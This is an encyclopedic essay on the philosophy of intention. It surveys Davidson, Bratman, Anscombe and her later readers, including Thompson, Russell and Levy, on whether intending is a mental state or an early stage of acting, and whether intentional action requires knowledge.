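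Davidson then asked what sort of state an intention could be. Like Anscombe, he denied that a person forms an intention by saying something, even inwardly. Promises depend on public conventions and create obligations, but someone who gives up a plan to build a squirrel house doesn't owe himself an apology. Davidson also denied that an intention is a belief about what one will do, or simply a desire. He might want to go to London next week but not intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more.

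Davidson answered that an intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action is desirable. A desire for something sweet corresponds to the judgement that eating this sweet would be good *in so far as* it is sweet. Someone can make that judgement while thinking the sweet is poisonous, and nobody should act on it alone. A person who intends to eat the sweet also judges that eating it is desirable, given everything else he believes about the situation. Those other beliefs are not part of what he intends. In Davidson's example, he intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow, though he would not eat it if he woke up without an appetite. Because he expects to be hungry, he intends to eat breakfast, not merely to eat it if he is hungry.

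He had earlier expected intending to be easy to understand once he had explained acting with an intention. He now thought that intending was the basic notion and that the others depend on it.

Michael Bratman objected to equating intentions with judgements of value, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, because people often choose between options when they know that neither is better. A sensible donkey faced with two identical bales of hay picks one. If intending to eat a bale means judging it better than the other, the donkey cannot intend to eat the one it picks. If intending to eat a bale means judging it no worse than the other, the donkey intends to eat both.

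People also act against their own judgement. A smoker concludes that she ought to quit and lights another cigarette. Davidson explained such cases by distinguishing two judgements. The smoker judges that quitting is best given everything she has considered, but her all-out judgement may still favour the cigarette. Luca Ferrero, in a chapter on intention for *A Companion to Davidson*, describes a failure that this explanation does not cover, in which someone makes the all-out judgement, sees that the time to act has come, and still does not act.

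### Settling on a plan

Bratman thought that Davidson had overlooked what people use intentions for. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) he described intentions as parts of plans. Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to visit the zoo on Thursday. That settles the matter, and she will not go back to comparing the zoo with the cinema unless something new comes up. Her plan is partial, since she can leave the choice of bus until Wednesday.

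Unlike even a very strong desire to see the zoo, her intention commits her to going, so that she will go on Thursday if nothing changes her mind or gets in her way. She also has to work out how to get there. If she believes that she must book a ticket but never intends to book one, she is being irrational, because she fails to meet a requirement that Bratman calls *means-end coherence*. Her intentions must also be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman says that he can reasonably want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but that he would be irrational to intend both.

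Bratman defends these requirements on practical grounds. People who can settle things in advance can decide while they are calm, carry out projects that take months, and arrange to meet their friends. They would lose most of these benefits if their plans conflicted or they reopened every decision. He therefore begins with intention for the future and explicitly departs from Anscombe, who began with what a person is doing now.

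Bratman does not claim that an intention gives a person an extra reason to act. If it did, someone who foolishly decided to walk home through a thunderstorm could make the walk sensible just by deciding to do it. But if an intention gives her no reason to act, it is less clear why she should do what it requires. The practical benefits of steady planning seem to show at most that the habit is useful, even when it leads her to do something silly. Bratman later replied that coherence requires only that people avoid a certain combination of attitudes. The woman who has not booked a ticket can meet this requirement by booking one or by giving up the zoo. He also came to think that consistent and coherent plans help people govern their own lives, which is valuable apart from what they achieve by it.

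Millgram, writing in 2026, still calls the view of intention as a mental state the standard one. *Disjunctivism about Intending*, which rejects the view, calls it "overwhelmingly predominant". Part of its appeal is that it can answer arguments that might otherwise favour Anscombe. Millgram finds one such argument near the beginning of her book. People have beliefs and wishes about the past, but nobody can intend the past. If an intention were just another mental state, it seems that it too could be about the past. But if the function of an intention is to direct action, as Bratman holds, it has to concern something the agent can still affect.

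### Two targets and one prize

Bratman used a series of examples about video games to argue against the simplest version of the mental-state view, which he called the *Simple View*. The Simple View says that a person who does something intentionally must intend to do that very thing.

In the first game, the player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilful and hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. Next, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits only target 1. His failure in the other game does not make this hit any less intentional.

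In the final version of the case, the two games are linked. Hitting either target wins a prize, but the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so nobody can hit both. Bratman knows this, but decides that trying for both will still give him a better chance of the prize, and again he hits target 1. He uses this case to argue against the Simple View.

1. Bratman hits target 1 intentionally.
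2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2. So if he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so it would have been irrational to intend to hit each of them.
5. But there was nothing irrational about the way he played.
6. So he did not intend to hit target 1, and the Simple View is false.

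In the linked games, it seems too weak to say that he intentionally hit *one of the two targets* but not target 1 in particular. He watches target 1, adjusts his aim to it with one hand, and stops trying when he sees that he has hit it. The weaker description would be right if he had fired a single shot at two targets standing close together.

Bratman concludes that doing something intentionally requires intending *something*, such as trying to hit each target, but not always the thing one does. In his later terms, the player "endeavours" to hit target 1, and a *guiding desire* controls his aim. The player moves his left hand with the intention of hitting target 1 in one sense of that phrase, although he does not intend to hit it.

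Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that Bratman's solution multiplies states that resemble intention. The player has an intention to try and a guiding desire to hit, and the guiding desire seems to do what we would expect an intention to do. Bratman also has to say that "with the intention of" is ambiguous. His theory therefore divides one of Anscombe's three uses of "intention" in two and does not explain how the three are connected.

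If guiding desires are simply intentions, the player intends to hit each target, and the Simple View still holds. But consistency then becomes a rule with exceptions. Intending two things that cannot both happen is usually a bad idea, but it makes sense when there is a prize for either. Bratman had considered this reply in 1984 and answered that the player does not need to break the rule, because he can win the prize by *trying* to hit each target. A defender of McCann can respond that trying to hit a target, with one's eye on it and one's hand following, is hard to tell apart from intending to hit it. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman credits McCann with an early version of a challenge that Joseph Raz later developed.

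The linked games show that a philosopher cannot hold both the Simple View and a strict rule of consistency, but they do not show which to give up. Bratman keeps the rule because he thinks of intentions mainly as parts of plans, and a plan to hit both targets would be useless. Someone who begins instead with what the player is doing at the controls has more reason to keep the Simple View.

### The man who shook too soon

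A man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The thought of what he is about to do makes him so nervous that he starts to shake. His intention has caused the movement he intended, but he isn't shaking intentionally.

Cases like this, which philosophers call *deviant causation*, are a problem for the idea that an action is intentional when the right mental state causes it. Davidson gave a similar example in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The desire and the belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, although he never chose to let go.

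In another kind of case, things go wrong outside the agent's body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong proposed that, for an act to be intentional, the chain of causes must roughly follow the agent's reasoning. The gunman had reasoned that the bullet would kill his enemy, not that pigs would, so the proposal correctly implies that he did not kill him intentionally. But it does not help with the man who shakes, because he meant to shake and does.

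Requiring the intention to cause the movement directly, with no nervousness in between, is too strict, because nerves and muscles have to work before anybody moves, and a person who intends to signal may first have to form the further intention to shake now. A better repair, developed by Irving Thalberg and Alfred Mele, requires the intention to *guide* the movement as it happens. A man who was shaking as a signal would stop when his confederate nodded, and might shake harder if the confederate looked away, while the nervous man would go on shaking in either case. Guidance of this sort also occurs in processes that nobody performs intentionally, such as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light, so a causal theorist can appeal to it without circularity. The repair also answers the worry that people often act without having formed an intention beforehand, since an intention can begin at the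 same time as the movement and keep it going.

The repair applies most directly to *basic* actions, which a person does not perform by doing something else, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions, but he still believed that they do cause them. According to Ferrero, Davidson had no reason to expect a definition of "the right way" in purely causal terms, because he thought that psychological explanations could not be translated into strict causal laws.

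Anscombe thought the search was hopeless because it began from a mistake. In "The Causation of Action" (1983), she denied that carrying out an intention "is a causal relation between act and intention". On her view, a man who shakes in order to signal is signalling by shaking, and his intention in shaking is the order between those two descriptions, not something that then produces the shaking. Asked why he is shaking, the nervous man can only say that he is frightened, which gives a cause and rejects the question "Why?" So Anscombe can tell the two men apart without examining how the shaking came about.

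But Anscombe has no analysis of the man who has two reasons for pumping and acts on only one. She can say that he is pumping in order to earn his wages and not in order to kill anyone. Davidson would ask what makes that true, and she would have to reply that "in order to" needs no further explanation. Davidson likewise leaves "in the right way" unexplained, so the problem of deviant causation does not clearly favor either of them. Despite the problem, one can still regard intention as a state of mind and accept that we cannot define what it is to carry one out.

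### Being wrong about one's own reasons

If an intention is a state of mind, other people have to infer it from what they can see. They may do this very easily, as when they see the player following target 1 with his hand. But their evidence could mislead them, and a person with a pure intention may not have given them any. The person who intends to build a squirrel house, however, normally knows what he intends without looking for signs of it.

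Davidson did not think this advantage made people infallible. He imagines someone who is poisoning Charles and believes he is doing it to spare Charles pain. The poisoner does want to spare him pain, but he also wants him out of the way. He may be wrong about which motive made him act, and on rare occasions he might accept evidence that he was. A modest version of the authority claim still holds, because a person's word about his reasons is usually more reliable than anyone else's guess.

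Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, nevertheless finds a larger role for the agent in Davidson's later theory, which he reads as making an agent's intention depend on first-person judgement. If intending to build a squirrel house just is judging, all-out, that building one is desirable, then nobody else can make that judgement for the agent. The agent fixes his intention in the sense that he makes up his mind. But his judgement is about building a squirrel house, not about himself. When he later tells someone what he intended, he is reporting a judgement he has already made, and he may report it wrongly.

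Davidson's view also preserves a qualified version of the perspective claim. The way an agent sees an action determines what he intends in doing it, but only if seeing it that way moved him to act. The man at the pump may sincerely tell himself that he went to work for his wages. If he went because he hated the party chiefs, he is mistaken on Davidson's view, and a neighbour who has heard him curse them for years may have a better idea of why he went.

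## Intending as already being on the way to acting, since 2000

Davidson concluded that a man who intends to build a squirrel house, but has not yet bought a board, must be in a certain state of mind. Since about 2000, a number of philosophers, most of them close readers of Anscombe, have agreed that the man's attitude will hardly change when he starts hammering, but have inferred that he is already at a very early stage of building. On their view, to intend to build a squirrel house is to be at some stage of building it.

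The dispute is easier to follow with a smaller project, such as making an omelette. On Tuesday evening Ben decides to make one for Wednesday's supper. On Wednesday he buys eggs on the way home, breaks them into a bowl at seven, and then stands by the stove while the butter melts. Nearly everyone would say that he is making an omelette both when he breaks the eggs and while he waits for the butter. Philosophers disagree about whether he is already making it on Tuesday night, when he has only decided to.

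### What Anscombe wrote about the future

In Holton's outline of *Intention*, only six of the 52 sections are about the expression of intention, three near the beginning and three at the end. Anscombe's best-known remark on the subject comes in between, in her discussion of the man at the pump. She compares "She's making tea" with "She's putting on the kettle in order to make tea", and thinks it obvious that neither description is better. She adds that people say "I am seeing my dentist" while still on the train.

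Anscombe limited this way of talking. The less we can take success for granted, she said, the more we need the words "in order to". A man going to London in order to make his uncle change his will would not say on the train that he is making his uncle change his will. So she denied that there is a sharp line between "I am doing it" and "I am going to do it", but not that there is a difference.

In sections 50 to 52, the last in the book, Anscombe extends her account of intention in acting to proposed actions. A remark about the future expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it. She also considers the remark "I am going for a walk, but I shall not go for a walk." The first half expresses an intention and the second an estimate, yet they contradict each other, because the same walk would make the first true and the second false. An intention for the future therefore concerns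 what happens in the world, as does the knowledge of the woman painting her wall. But Anscombe ends with cases in which intention and estimate diverge, such as a man who is as certain as possible that he will break down under torture and is still determined not to.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe did not think that future intention needed further explanation once she had dealt with intentional action and the intention with which people act. This is much weaker than the claim that Ben is already making an omelette on Tuesday. In section 4 she allowed that a man can have a complete intention even if he does nothing to carry it out. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise attributes to her the idea of a "pure" intention for the future, which someone may have before doing anything to carry it out.

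Richard Moran and Martin Stone think that Anscombe held the stronger view. They rely on the passage about the camera, where three answers to "Why?" are interchangeable. Philip Clark, reviewing a collection of essays on Anscombe for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, noticed that they stop quoting just before the words "asked when I go upstairs". These words matter because they show that the person in the example is already on the stairs. If someone says at lunch that she will fetch her camera after dinner, her remark may not explain anything she is doing.

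Anscombe's readers followed her in seeing doing something and going to do it as continuous, and in refusing to treat future intention as a separate subject. They added the general claim that anyone who intends to do something has already started.

### How her readers built the theory

In 2000, Kevin Falvey drew attention to the *openness* of the progressive, the verb form in "Ben is making an omelette". That sentence does not imply that Ben will ever finish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the simplest theory based on this is that intending to do something is the same as doing it intentionally, though perhaps almost all of it is still to come. One point in the theory's favour is that people readily say, "Ben is making an omelette tomorrow."

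That evidence is weak. People also say "The bank is closing at noon tomorrow" when someone has arranged the closing but nobody has begun it. A follower of Bratman could reply that the sentence about Ben reports his plan. If a friend rings on Tuesday while Ben is brushing his teeth and asks what he is doing, Ben can't truthfully answer, "I'm making an omelette."

In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson denies that intending is a state, because states are static. Nobody gets further with being tall, for example, but someone who intends to make an omelette can get further with it or fall behind. Thompson holds that such a person is in progress towards having intentionally made one, even if the progress is so slight or so badly interrupted that it would be odd to say "He is making an omelette." His version of the view therefore does not depend on what people would naturally say. He describes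 "I am going to" as expressing the "prospective imperfective", a verb form for what is under way but still lies ahead.

Thompson wrote little more than this about future intention. Yair Levy, who criticizes the theory in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, thinks Thompson's main subject was how actions explain one another, and that others have had to work out what his account implies about future intention.

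In *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention*, Moran and Stone point out that the first of Anscombe's three headings is the *expression* of an intention, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk", though most philosophers write as if it were having an intention. They take an expression of intention to be the kind of thing a person says in answer to "Why?". Such an answer explains what is going on by fitting it into a larger whole that is still in progress. "I'm making an omelette" explains the broken eggs in this way, and "I'm going to make an omelette" explains the shopping.

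Clark asks what Ben's words could explain on Tuesday, when nothing is going on yet. If Ben falls ill on Wednesday morning, the shopping will never happen. Moran and Stone might reply that his words *would* have explained the shopping if he had done any. But then the intention and the shopping seem to be separate things, and it is again tempting to call the intention a state. They might instead insist that Ben must already be doing something about the omelette on Tuesday. Clark thinks this reply would save the theory but has little support in Anscombe's text.

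In *Intending, acting, and doing* (2017), Luca Ferrero treats everything from deciding to make an omelette to finishing it as a single course of intelligent guidance. People divide it into "intending" and "doing" at different points depending on the context. If Ben is at the shop and his flatmate is about to order a pizza, he can ring her and say, "Don't, I'm making an omelette." If she wants to know whether he has a hand free to hold the phone, he should instead say that he is in the shop.

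Russell (2018), in *Intention as action under development*, distinguishes intending from doing more firmly. He says an intention is an immature action, just as a tadpole is an immature frog. Intending and doing are therefore really different, but as two stages of one thing.

In a later paper, *The Myth of a State of Intending*, Russell (2021) argues that an intention to bake bread is an intentional baking of bread that so far consists of preparatory steps, such as buying flour, that make it possible to finish. When the baker kneads the dough, he is doing part of what baking bread consists in, and we say that he is baking. For Russell, the baking is intentional because it explains its own parts, since the baker is kneading because he is baking bread. The kneading belongs to the baking because the baker is using his *instrumental know-how*, his knowledge of how to bake bread by kneading dough.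 On the mental-state view, by contrast, the baking is intentional because an intention causes it.

### Why he is breaking the eggs

One of the two main arguments for the theory is that what a person intends is something one can do, as we would expect if intending is being on the way to doing something. Ben believes *that* it is raining and hopes *that* it will stop, but he intends *to* make an omelette. Rewriting this as an intention that something be the case changes its meaning. "He intends that there will be an omelette" leaves open that his flatmate will cook it, and "He intends that he will be making an omelette" leaves open that he will never finish.

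Philosophers who think intentions are mental states can explain this too. If an intention is a state whose function is to guide what it represents, it has to represent something that a person can guide from start to finish, which is an action. They can also deny the premise of this argument for the continuity between intending and acting, that people intend only their own actions. A mother may intend that her son learn to swim, for example. Ferrero, though a leading defender of the continuity, rejects the premise himself in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (2013). He allows that a person's own agency comes into all her intentions, but only in a formal and generic way.

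The argument from explanation is Thompson's own. We can explain both what Ben does and what he intends to do by something he is doing or by something he intends.

| | Explained by what he is doing | Explained by what he intends |
|---|---|---|
| He is breaking eggs | because he is making an omelette | because he intends to make an omelette |
| He intends to break eggs | because he is making an omelette | because he intends to make an omelette |

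Thompson calls explanations by what someone is doing *naïve* and explanations by what someone intends *sophisticated*. Whenever a naïve explanation is true, the sophisticated one seems to be true as well. If Ben is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, then he is breaking them because he intends to make one. On the mental-state view, the first explanation cites an event in the kitchen and the second cites a state of Ben's mind, so defenders of that view need to explain why the second is true whenever the first is. On Thompson's view, both explain a smaller action in progress by a larger one, and the intention with which Ben breaks the eggs is the larger action in progress that explains his breaking them.

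This is not a proof either. Someone who thinks intention is a mental state can say that the two explanations go together because nobody makes an omelette intentionally without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the demand for unity can count against Thompson. If Ben is breaking three eggs because the recipe requires three, he is breaking three because he *believes* that it does. Belief is a state of mind, and since intentions explain actions in much the same way as beliefs do, intention seems to be one too.

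Levy thinks that naïve explanations are sometimes better than sophisticated ones. Suppose a chief executive is interviewing candidates for several jobs. The naïve explanation is that she is expanding the business, and the sophisticated one is that she intends to. If her plans had stalled, she might still intend to expand but put off hiring anyone. So the interviews are more likely given that she is expanding the business than given only that she intends to. Adding that her intention is causing the business to grow doesn't remove this difference, because news of her intention might have provoked a hostile takeover that made the business grow instead. Levy's point about probability is correct, but it may show little about intention, because hiring people is part of expanding a business, and we would expect a whole to make its parts likely.

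Russell's argument is more ambitious. Someone who intends to order dinner is more likely than someone who merely wants to order it to think about restaurants, turn down conflicting plans, and stop wondering whether to order. Bratman held that a state of mind causes all three. Russell argues instead that an intention consists of preparatory steps, which include thinking about restaurants and avoiding conflicts but not continuing to wonder whether to order. This explains why someone who intends to order dinner is already doing something towards it, but it explains less well why they will go on to the next step an hour later.

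Russell also tries to do without Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence. Anna intends to be in Vancouver by midnight, knows that she must take the next flight, and does not intend to take it. Drawing on work by Joseph Raz and others, Russell argues that if she has decisive reason to be in Vancouver, she has decisive reason to take the flight and is ignoring it, so we don't also need a requirement on her states of mind. But Anna would seem just as muddled if her reasons for going to Vancouver were silly, and then this explanation would not apply.

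Finally, Russell borrows Ferrero's condition that forming an intention should not turn out to be a way of manipulating oneself. Suppose a woman wants to nap at noon and fears she will forget, so in the morning she takes a pill that will put her to sleep at twelve. If forming an intention means putting oneself into a state that will cause one's later behaviour, it looks uncomfortably similar to taking the pill. For Russell, forming an intention is just starting to act. His opponents can answer that the pill works whether or not the woman still sees any point in a nap at noon, whereas an intention normally lasts only until she changes her mind.

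The theory also implies the Simple View, that people intend whatever they do intentionally. Bratman's example of linked video games need not be a serious problem for the view, because a player can be on the way to hitting each of two targets even if he can hit only one.

### Nothing done yet

Some actions need no preparation. A woman who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow does not have to do anything about it until then.

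George Wilson argued in 1989 that nobody has an entirely pure intention. On his view, someone who intends to do something later is always doing something now for the sake of it, even if she is only biding her time or looking out for an opportunity. This is plausible of the woman if she keeps glancing at the clock, but less plausible of Ben when he is asleep on Tuesday night. A novelist is still writing her novel while she sleeps, but she has already written some pages of it.

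Will Small, who extended Thompson's account to the future, looked for the missing progress in what the agent knows. When Ben breaks eggs to make an omelette, his actions are connected as means and end. On Tuesday, before he has started, they can be connected only in his thought about how he could make one. Having such a thought also separates intending from wishing. Ben need not have decided which pan to use, but he must have some idea of his options.

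Levy objects that people can intend to do things without any idea of how to do them. Levy's example is an academic who intends to go on sabbatical abroad in three years. He has never done it before, knows only that colleagues have managed it, and has put off finding out how. His intention is no more than an entry in a mental diary, but Levy sees no reason to deny that it is an intention.

Small could reply that the academic has only decided to look into a sabbatical one day. But if a college offers the academic a job for that year, he may turn it down because he will be away. Russell would count turning it down as a preparatory step, yet the academic seems to have had the intention before the offer came.

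In his own theory, Levy gives up the idea that intending is being on the way to acting, but keeps the idea that action comes first. He models the theory on *disjunctivism* about perception, the view that seeing a tomato and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if the person can't tell them apart. According to Levy, someone acting with the intention of making an omelette is either intentionally making one or engaged in some kind of botched omelette-making, perhaps because the eggs are rotten. No state of intending is common to both cases. We understand the botched case through the successful one, as we understand a broken clock by knowing what a working clock does.

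An opponent may cite a blindfolded person who thinks she has raised her arm when it has in fact just become paralysed. Everything seems to her as it would if she had raised it, so the opponent may conclude that her state of mind is the same in both cases. Levy replies that this case is too unusual to support a general theory. Someone whose action is going wrong normally behaves differently from someone whose action is going well. She tries again, for instance, or looks for another way to do it.

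Levy does accept that an intention for the future is a state of mind. If Ben's intention on Tuesday lasts, he will either make an omelette or botch one because of it. The intention may even be a plan of Bratman's kind, and it disappears when the time comes to act. The sabbatical then poses no difficulty. But Levy has to say that at seven on Wednesday one thing stops and something quite different begins, although Ben's attitude to his supper hardly changes. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, offers a more natural picture, in which an intention for the future persists until its time comes and then becomes an intention in action, one that the person is carrying out.

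In *The Priority of Intentional Action*, Levy seeks further support in studies of infants, who tend to look longer at unexpected events. Amanda Woodward showed five-month-olds a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the same place and took the other toy than when it followed the first toy to its new position. They seem to have seen the hand as going after something. Evidence that infants recognize *intentions* appears at a later age. Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to pull an object apart. The children then pulled it apart themselves, which suggests that they had grasped what the adult meant to do. Other researchers who repeated the experiment with 12-month-olds did not get this result.

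Levy concludes that the concept of acting intentionally is prior to the concept of intending. He recognizes that the order of learning alone does not establish this, since people might rebuild an early concept out of later ones, but he argues that the early concept persists into adulthood. Even so, priority among concepts does not show that acting intentionally is itself prior to intending. Children learn to recognize a fever before they know anything about infections, yet the infection causes the fever. The evidence about infants also doesn't favor Levy's theory over Thompson's or the reverse, because both explain intention in terms of action.

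### Buying the poison

A woman who buys flour and eggs, meaning to bake the following week, seems to have prepared to bake without having begun. Criminal law uses this distinction, generally punishing people for attempting a crime but not for merely preparing for one. An English court cleared a man of attempted theft after he climbed on to the track at a greyhound race, hoping that the organizers would cancel the race and return his stake, because he had not yet "embarked upon the crime proper". Paul (2014), in *Embarking on a Crime*, uses the legal distinction to argue against Thompson.

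Paul thinks that people would count as guilty too early if a court asked when the man began *trying* to steal. A woman can be crossing a road and never get across, but as soon as she is trying to cross, she has tried to cross. If a bank robber called Jones eats an extra bowl of cereal to be strong enough for the robbery, he might then already be guilty of attempted robbery while he is eating.

Paul proposes that a person has attempted a crime once we can correctly say that he is *doing* it. Brown intends to poison his great-aunt. He is not yet poisoning her when he crosses the street to buy rat poison, but perhaps he is when he puts it in her omelette, even though she hasn't felt any effects. The difference depends partly on Brown's beliefs. A step is mere preparation if he takes it because he thinks he still lacks something he needs, such as the poison, the opportunity or the skill.

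According to Paul, Thompson can't treat this difference as a deep one. He would explain Jones's shopping by saying, "Jones is buying a ski mask because he is robbing a bank tomorrow." If the robbery were wholly in the future, it could not explain what Jones is doing today, so Thompson has to say that it is already under way. The explanation is then the same whether Jones is intending, preparing or robbing. Paul counts this against Thompson's theory, since the law has a good reason to distinguish these stages. If Jones has not yet attempted anything, he still has an incentive to change his mind.

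Thompson accepts that "is robbing" has a stricter use, as when we ask when someone *started* to rob the bank. Ferrero can add that a courtroom is one of the contexts in which people need to draw a line. Russell's reply is the most complete, because he already distinguishes the steps that make an action possible from the steps that it consists in. Early and late stages can differ in ways that matter and still be stages of one thing, as a tadpole and a frog are one animal at two ages. The incentive to turn back is also a reason about the effects of punishment, and it would be just as good a reason if Jones were at an early stage of robbing the bank. Paul herself thinks that states may forbid even preparing for terrorist offences. Her cases show that the theory needs to distinguish early stages from late ones, which Russell's version does.

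### If there is nothing on the radio

Ben's omelette is at least something a person could be on the way to making. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists intentions that are harder to describe this way. A woman intends not to be hit by a car as she walks home. She intends to have either a drink with dinner or a dessert afterwards, but not both. She intends to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio.

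Defenders of the theory can explain the example of the cars. The woman is on the way to getting home safely, and looking both ways and keeping to the pavement are parts of doing that. Anscombe's man who is determined not to break down under torture is a harder case, because he may have nothing to do except go on refusing. We could say that he is holding out, which is something under way, but he can only continue holding out or give up, whereas the theory explains intending as progress towards finishing.

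The book and the radio raise a different problem. Paul points out that when a process is directed at an outcome that does not occur, we assume something went wrong. Suppose there is a good concert on the radio and the woman listens to it. She has not read a book, but nothing has gone wrong or interrupted her. It seems to follow that she was never on the way to reading one. Perhaps she was on the way to spending the evening with the book or the radio, depending on the programmes, but it is somewhat contrived to call that an action she had begun. Bratman's account avoids this problem, because a plan can easily contain an "if" or a "not".

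### The shortest way home

The Stanford Encyclopedia presents another case as more telling. A woman intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning without noticing, so tonight's walk can no longer be the shortest. If she is not on the way to walking home by the shortest route, the theory is false, because she still intends to. If she is on the way to it, then people can be on the way to doing something that has become impossible.

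Paul holds that people are doing something only if it is possible, in a generous sense, that they will succeed. She discusses a real case in which Carole Hargis and her lover tried to kill Hargis's husband by putting a tarantula in his blackberry pie, but the tarantula was not venomous. Paul denies that they were poisoning him, just as she denies that Don Quixote was fighting giants when he charged at the windmills. She thinks Thompson and his allies defer too much to what people think they are doing.

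A defender of the theory can agree with Paul about the pie and still say that Hargis was on the way to *killing* her husband, because she could have found out that the pie was harmless and tried something else. The woman walking home can't make up for her mistake in this way, so the theory has to allow progress that has no chance of success. Thompson does allow that progress may be ineffectual, and Russell listed impossible actions among the problems that his comparison with living things could solve. The comparison helps somewhat, because a tadpole with a fatal defect is still an immature frog.

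But a biologist can say what makes the doomed tadpole an immature frog, for example that its parents were frogs. It is harder to say what makes the woman's walk a failed attempt at the shortest route rather than a successful start on a slightly longer one, since she is actually walking the longer one. The obvious answer is that she *intends* to take the shortest. But if the theory's defenders say this, they are using her intention to explain what she is on the way to doing, when they had promised to explain the intention in terms of her being on the way.

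### What makes it an omelette

Other people can often see how far someone has got. Ben's flatmate may notice the eggs in his bag, and by ten past seven she only has to look at the stove. She may know more about his progress than he does, if she has lent the frying pan to a neighbour and forgotten to tell him. But in the shop, buying eggs for an omelette looks the same as buying eggs for a cake. The earlier the stage, the less evidence other people have, and on Tuesday night they have none.

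Russell faces this difficulty in the case of Gertrude, who is putting her book away because she intends to swim. He says that she is using her knowledge of how to swim by first putting her book away. He asks what makes that so, writes "Good question!" and leaves it for another occasion, adding only that the answer will not mention her intention. Her know-how alone cannot explain why this is so, because she presumably also knows how to cook supper by first putting her book away, and she has both pieces of knowledge as she closes the book.

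What she does next can't always settle it, because someone may ring the doorbell before she does anything. We could look instead at what she would do in various circumstances. For example, she might go back to her book if the pool were shut. But many philosophers think that being in a state of mind just is being ready to behave in one way or another as circumstances change, so this answer concedes most of the mental-state view.

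An Anscombean can answer better by appealing to Gertrude's own understanding of what she is doing. She is putting the book away *in order to swim*, and she knows this without watching herself, as Vashti knows that the egg is for a soufflé. This supports the perspective claim. It also makes what she intends depend on something mental, but the mental-state view adds that the intention can exist without the action. The Anscombean can reply that Gertrude's understanding gives her movements their order and is not a separate thing from them, just as the meaning of a sentence on a blackboard is not a separate thing from the chalk.

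This reply requires the agent to have already done something that his understanding could put in order. On Tuesday night Ben has done nothing of the kind, and Small in effect admits this when he locates the order in the agent's thought. Thompson's followers may call Ben's decision the first stage of making an omelette, and Bratman may call it a state that will guide him tomorrow. It is hard to find a fact about Tuesday on which they disagree, but they do disagree about Wednesday. For Bratman, the decision will cause Ben to buy the eggs, whereas for Thompson, buying them will be a further stage of something Ben has already begun.

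Ben cannot make it true that he intends to make an omelette just by saying so, on either account. Suppose he tells his flatmate on Tuesday that he is going to make an omelette on Wednesday evening, although he has just booked a restaurant table for seven o'clock that evening and remembers the booking. Bratman would say that he has no plan to make an omelette, and Thompson would say that he is not on the way to making one. The flatmate would be right not to believe him, having heard him on the phone to the restaurant.

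## Whether one can act intentionally without knowing it, 1963 to today

When Gertrude puts her book away in order to swim, she knows what she is doing without watching herself. Anscombe thought that people have this knowledge of everything they do intentionally, which is why the man with the squeaky saw could reject the question "Why?" by saying he had not noticed the noise. Much of the authority claim rests on this *knowledge requirement*. If it is false, Gertrude's flatmate may sometimes know what she is intentionally doing when she does not know it herself.

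### Ten carbon copies

In "Knowing What I Am Doing" (1963), Keith Donnellan pointed out that people can sensibly say they thought they were doing something but were not. Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* (2020), illustrates this with someone who thinks she is turning on a radio that turns out to be broken. Frey (2023), who gives agents' self-knowledge a central place in intentional action, counts Donnellan and Davidson among the early critics of the requirement that agents know what they are intentionally doing. A counterexample to that requirement needs someone who is doing something intentionally without knowing it. The radio case is not one, because the woman is not turning the radio on.

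In 1971, Davidson described a man who presses hard as he writes in order to make ten copies at once, with carbon paper between the sheets to transfer the writing to the ones beneath. The man can't see the lower sheets and isn't very confident that the writing is reaching the last one. Davidson thought that he may still be making ten copies intentionally, even though "all he knows is that he is trying". Davidson kept a weaker requirement, that the man must know what he is doing under *some* description, such as "writing".

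For many years nearly all philosophers of action thought that examples like this refuted the knowledge requirement. Gilbert Harman and David Velleman defended a link between intention and belief by replying that such a man intends only to *try* to make ten copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two difficulties for this reply. First, if the man presses too lightly and gets six copies, he has still tried, so he has apparently done all he intended. Second, a forgetful woman may intend to post her bills on the way to work but doubt that she will even try, because she suspects she will walk past the postbox.

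In 2011 Michael Thompson argued that an ordinary copier knows what he is doing. He can lift the sheets, see that the last one is too faint, and write it out again. This is all part of making ten copies, so he can know throughout that he is making them, just as a woman can know that she is crossing a road whether or not she gets across. If the copier has only one chance, Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket. We can call his success intentional if we like, but it is not an example of what Anscombe was writing about. Will Small says that such a man can only aspire to make ten copies, and Ben Wolfson accepts that people do fewer things intentionally than most of us suppose.

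Thompson's reply works well for tasks that people can check and repeat. It works less well if, as Haase argues in *Knowing What I Have Done* (2018), knowing what one is doing must include knowing what one has done so far. A copier who reaches the last line without knowing whether any of the writing has gone through to the tenth sheet lacks part of that knowledge.

Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis, in *Essentially Intentional Action*, give a better counterexample, adapted from Schwenkler's lucky man at the pump. A woman's house has run out of water, and she goes out on a pitch-black night to work the pump. Her landlord has told her that it works. He is right, but he often lies, so she doesn't know that it works. Since nobody can be replenishing a water supply with a pump that won't start, she doesn't know even that she *is replenishing* it. It doesn't help that "she is replenishing it" could be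 true even if she never finished. Yet she knows how to use a pump, there is nothing strange about her task, and she seems to be doing it intentionally.

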